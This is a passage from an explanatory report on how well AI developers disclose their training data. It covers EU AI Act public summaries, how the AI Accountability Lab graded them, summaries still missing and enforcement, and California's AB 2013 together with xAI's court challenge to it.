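| Midjourney image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

Midjourney's summary ranks second from last of the 64 graded, above only the one for Microsoft's Phi-4, a language model. Most of the 64 are for language models.

The grades measure how well a provider completed the form, so a high grade doesn't mean outsiders know much about the images. The lab leaves out checks that don't apply, and a company that uses only licensed data has few details to provide. Blankvoort and colleagues make this point about Bria 3.2. Bria doesn't have to name the agencies that supplied its 479 million images, while a company that crawls the web has to list its main domains.

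OpenAI links to its summaries from a help page, *EU AI Act*. The AI Accountability Lab gave GPT Images 2.0 the same grades as OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5. The lab's detailed notes on the language model, *GPT-5.5* (2026), report that Common Crawl was the only large public dataset OpenAI named, and that OpenAI did not properly list the main domains it had crawled. The lab also marked OpenAI down for leaving out demographic characteristics. The summary for GPT Images 2.0 may differ in these details, since the grades combine many checks.

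Meta also lost marks because it linked to other pages for some key information instead of putting it in the summary, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Image*.

### Missing summaries and enforcement

Companies were slow to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing major models without publishing meaningful summaries. When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026, they found four summaries and one similar document from Microsoft. They did not find Adobe's summary, which is dated November 2025, so either the search missed it or Adobe posted it after the search.

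Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that month that they were still working to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Mistral did not reply. The researchers offered to discuss their findings with the four providers that had published summaries. Only the Swiss group behind the language model Apertus had responded when they wrote their paper, and it said it would use the criticisms to improve its next summary.

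AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the lab had found 39 summaries by the start of enforcement and believed another 20 were missing. It also reports that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, and that some had put their summaries on pages the researchers found only by accident.

The lab has since found 80 summaries, but its list of missing ones has grown to 46 as companies release more models. The lab calls this list preliminary, and some of the missing summaries may exist where it has not searched. The list includes Google's Imagen 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Bria's FIBO 1.5, and four versions of FLUX.2. The missing FLUX.2 summaries also leave a gap in the record for FLUX 3, because Black Forest Labs used images from FLUX.2 to train it.

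The lab, citing Euractiv, says the AI Office is investigating compliance, but reports no fines. The Commission's notice allows the office to check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and to request corrections. Midjourney's answer about domains seems an obvious candidate for correction, since the form asks for names such as "example.com". But the office could not use the form to demand a count of women engineers, because no field requires one.

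The Commission defends the limited detail as a compromise between transparency and trade secrets. It can revise the form, and it recommends that companies voluntarily tell people with a legitimate interest whether they used material from a particular website. A researcher might be able to ask about a stock-photo agency's site, for example. The answer would show whether the company used material from the site, but not the proportion of women in the images.

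### California's AB 2013

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, so it doesn't give older systems the extra time that the EU does. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that developers have to publish a high-level summary covering 12 topics. These include:

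- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number and types of data points
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether it contains copyrighted or personal material
- how and why the developer cleaned or changed it
- when the developer collected and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Like the EU form, this list does not include the proportions of people shown. The law also provides no standard form and sets no penalties of its own. Penalties would most likely come from California's Unfair Competition Law.

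OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in one short text. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and puts the total at "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual material. It names no dataset and does not separate the data for OpenAI's image generators from the data for its language models. In 2021, OpenAI was more specific about the data for the first DALL·E.

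OpenAI states on its California page that it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021. These dates cover everything from chatbots to image generators, so researchers cannot use them to identify which version of the web a particular image generator was trained on.

xAI has asked the federal courts to stop California from enforcing the law against it. In its request for an injunction, xAI argued that information about its datasets is a trade secret and that forcing the company to publish it would amount to taking its property. It also argued that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by compelling the company to describe how it builds its product. Popular AI reports that xAI also considers the law too vague, and fears that even a partial list of sources would help rivals decide what data to collect.

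California replies that the summaries are factual descriptions of a product and don't require companies to reveal trade secrets. Its lawyers argue that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where biases might come from. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state described this transparency as "an important governmental interest". In the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free speech group supports the state, arguing that large technology companies control too much of the information about how their systems work.

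The state's argument about bias is reasonable in principle, but OpenAI's page shows that a high-level summary may contribute little. Nobody could use it to tell whether an imbalance in GPT-4o's pictures of doctors came from public images, licensed images or synthetic data. A more detailed summary could name the sources and describe the filters, which would at least give researchers specific causes to test.

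On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block the law temporarily. He found that the company had not shown it was likely to win, and treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, which heard arguments on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end.

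The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision as of 28 November, and the law remains in force. Its ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary protection while the case continues. The constitutional questions would remain open, as would how much detail a summary needs. California's lawyers have defended the law as requiring only high-level descriptions, so even if the state won completely, a developer would not have to count how many of the engineers in its training images are women.
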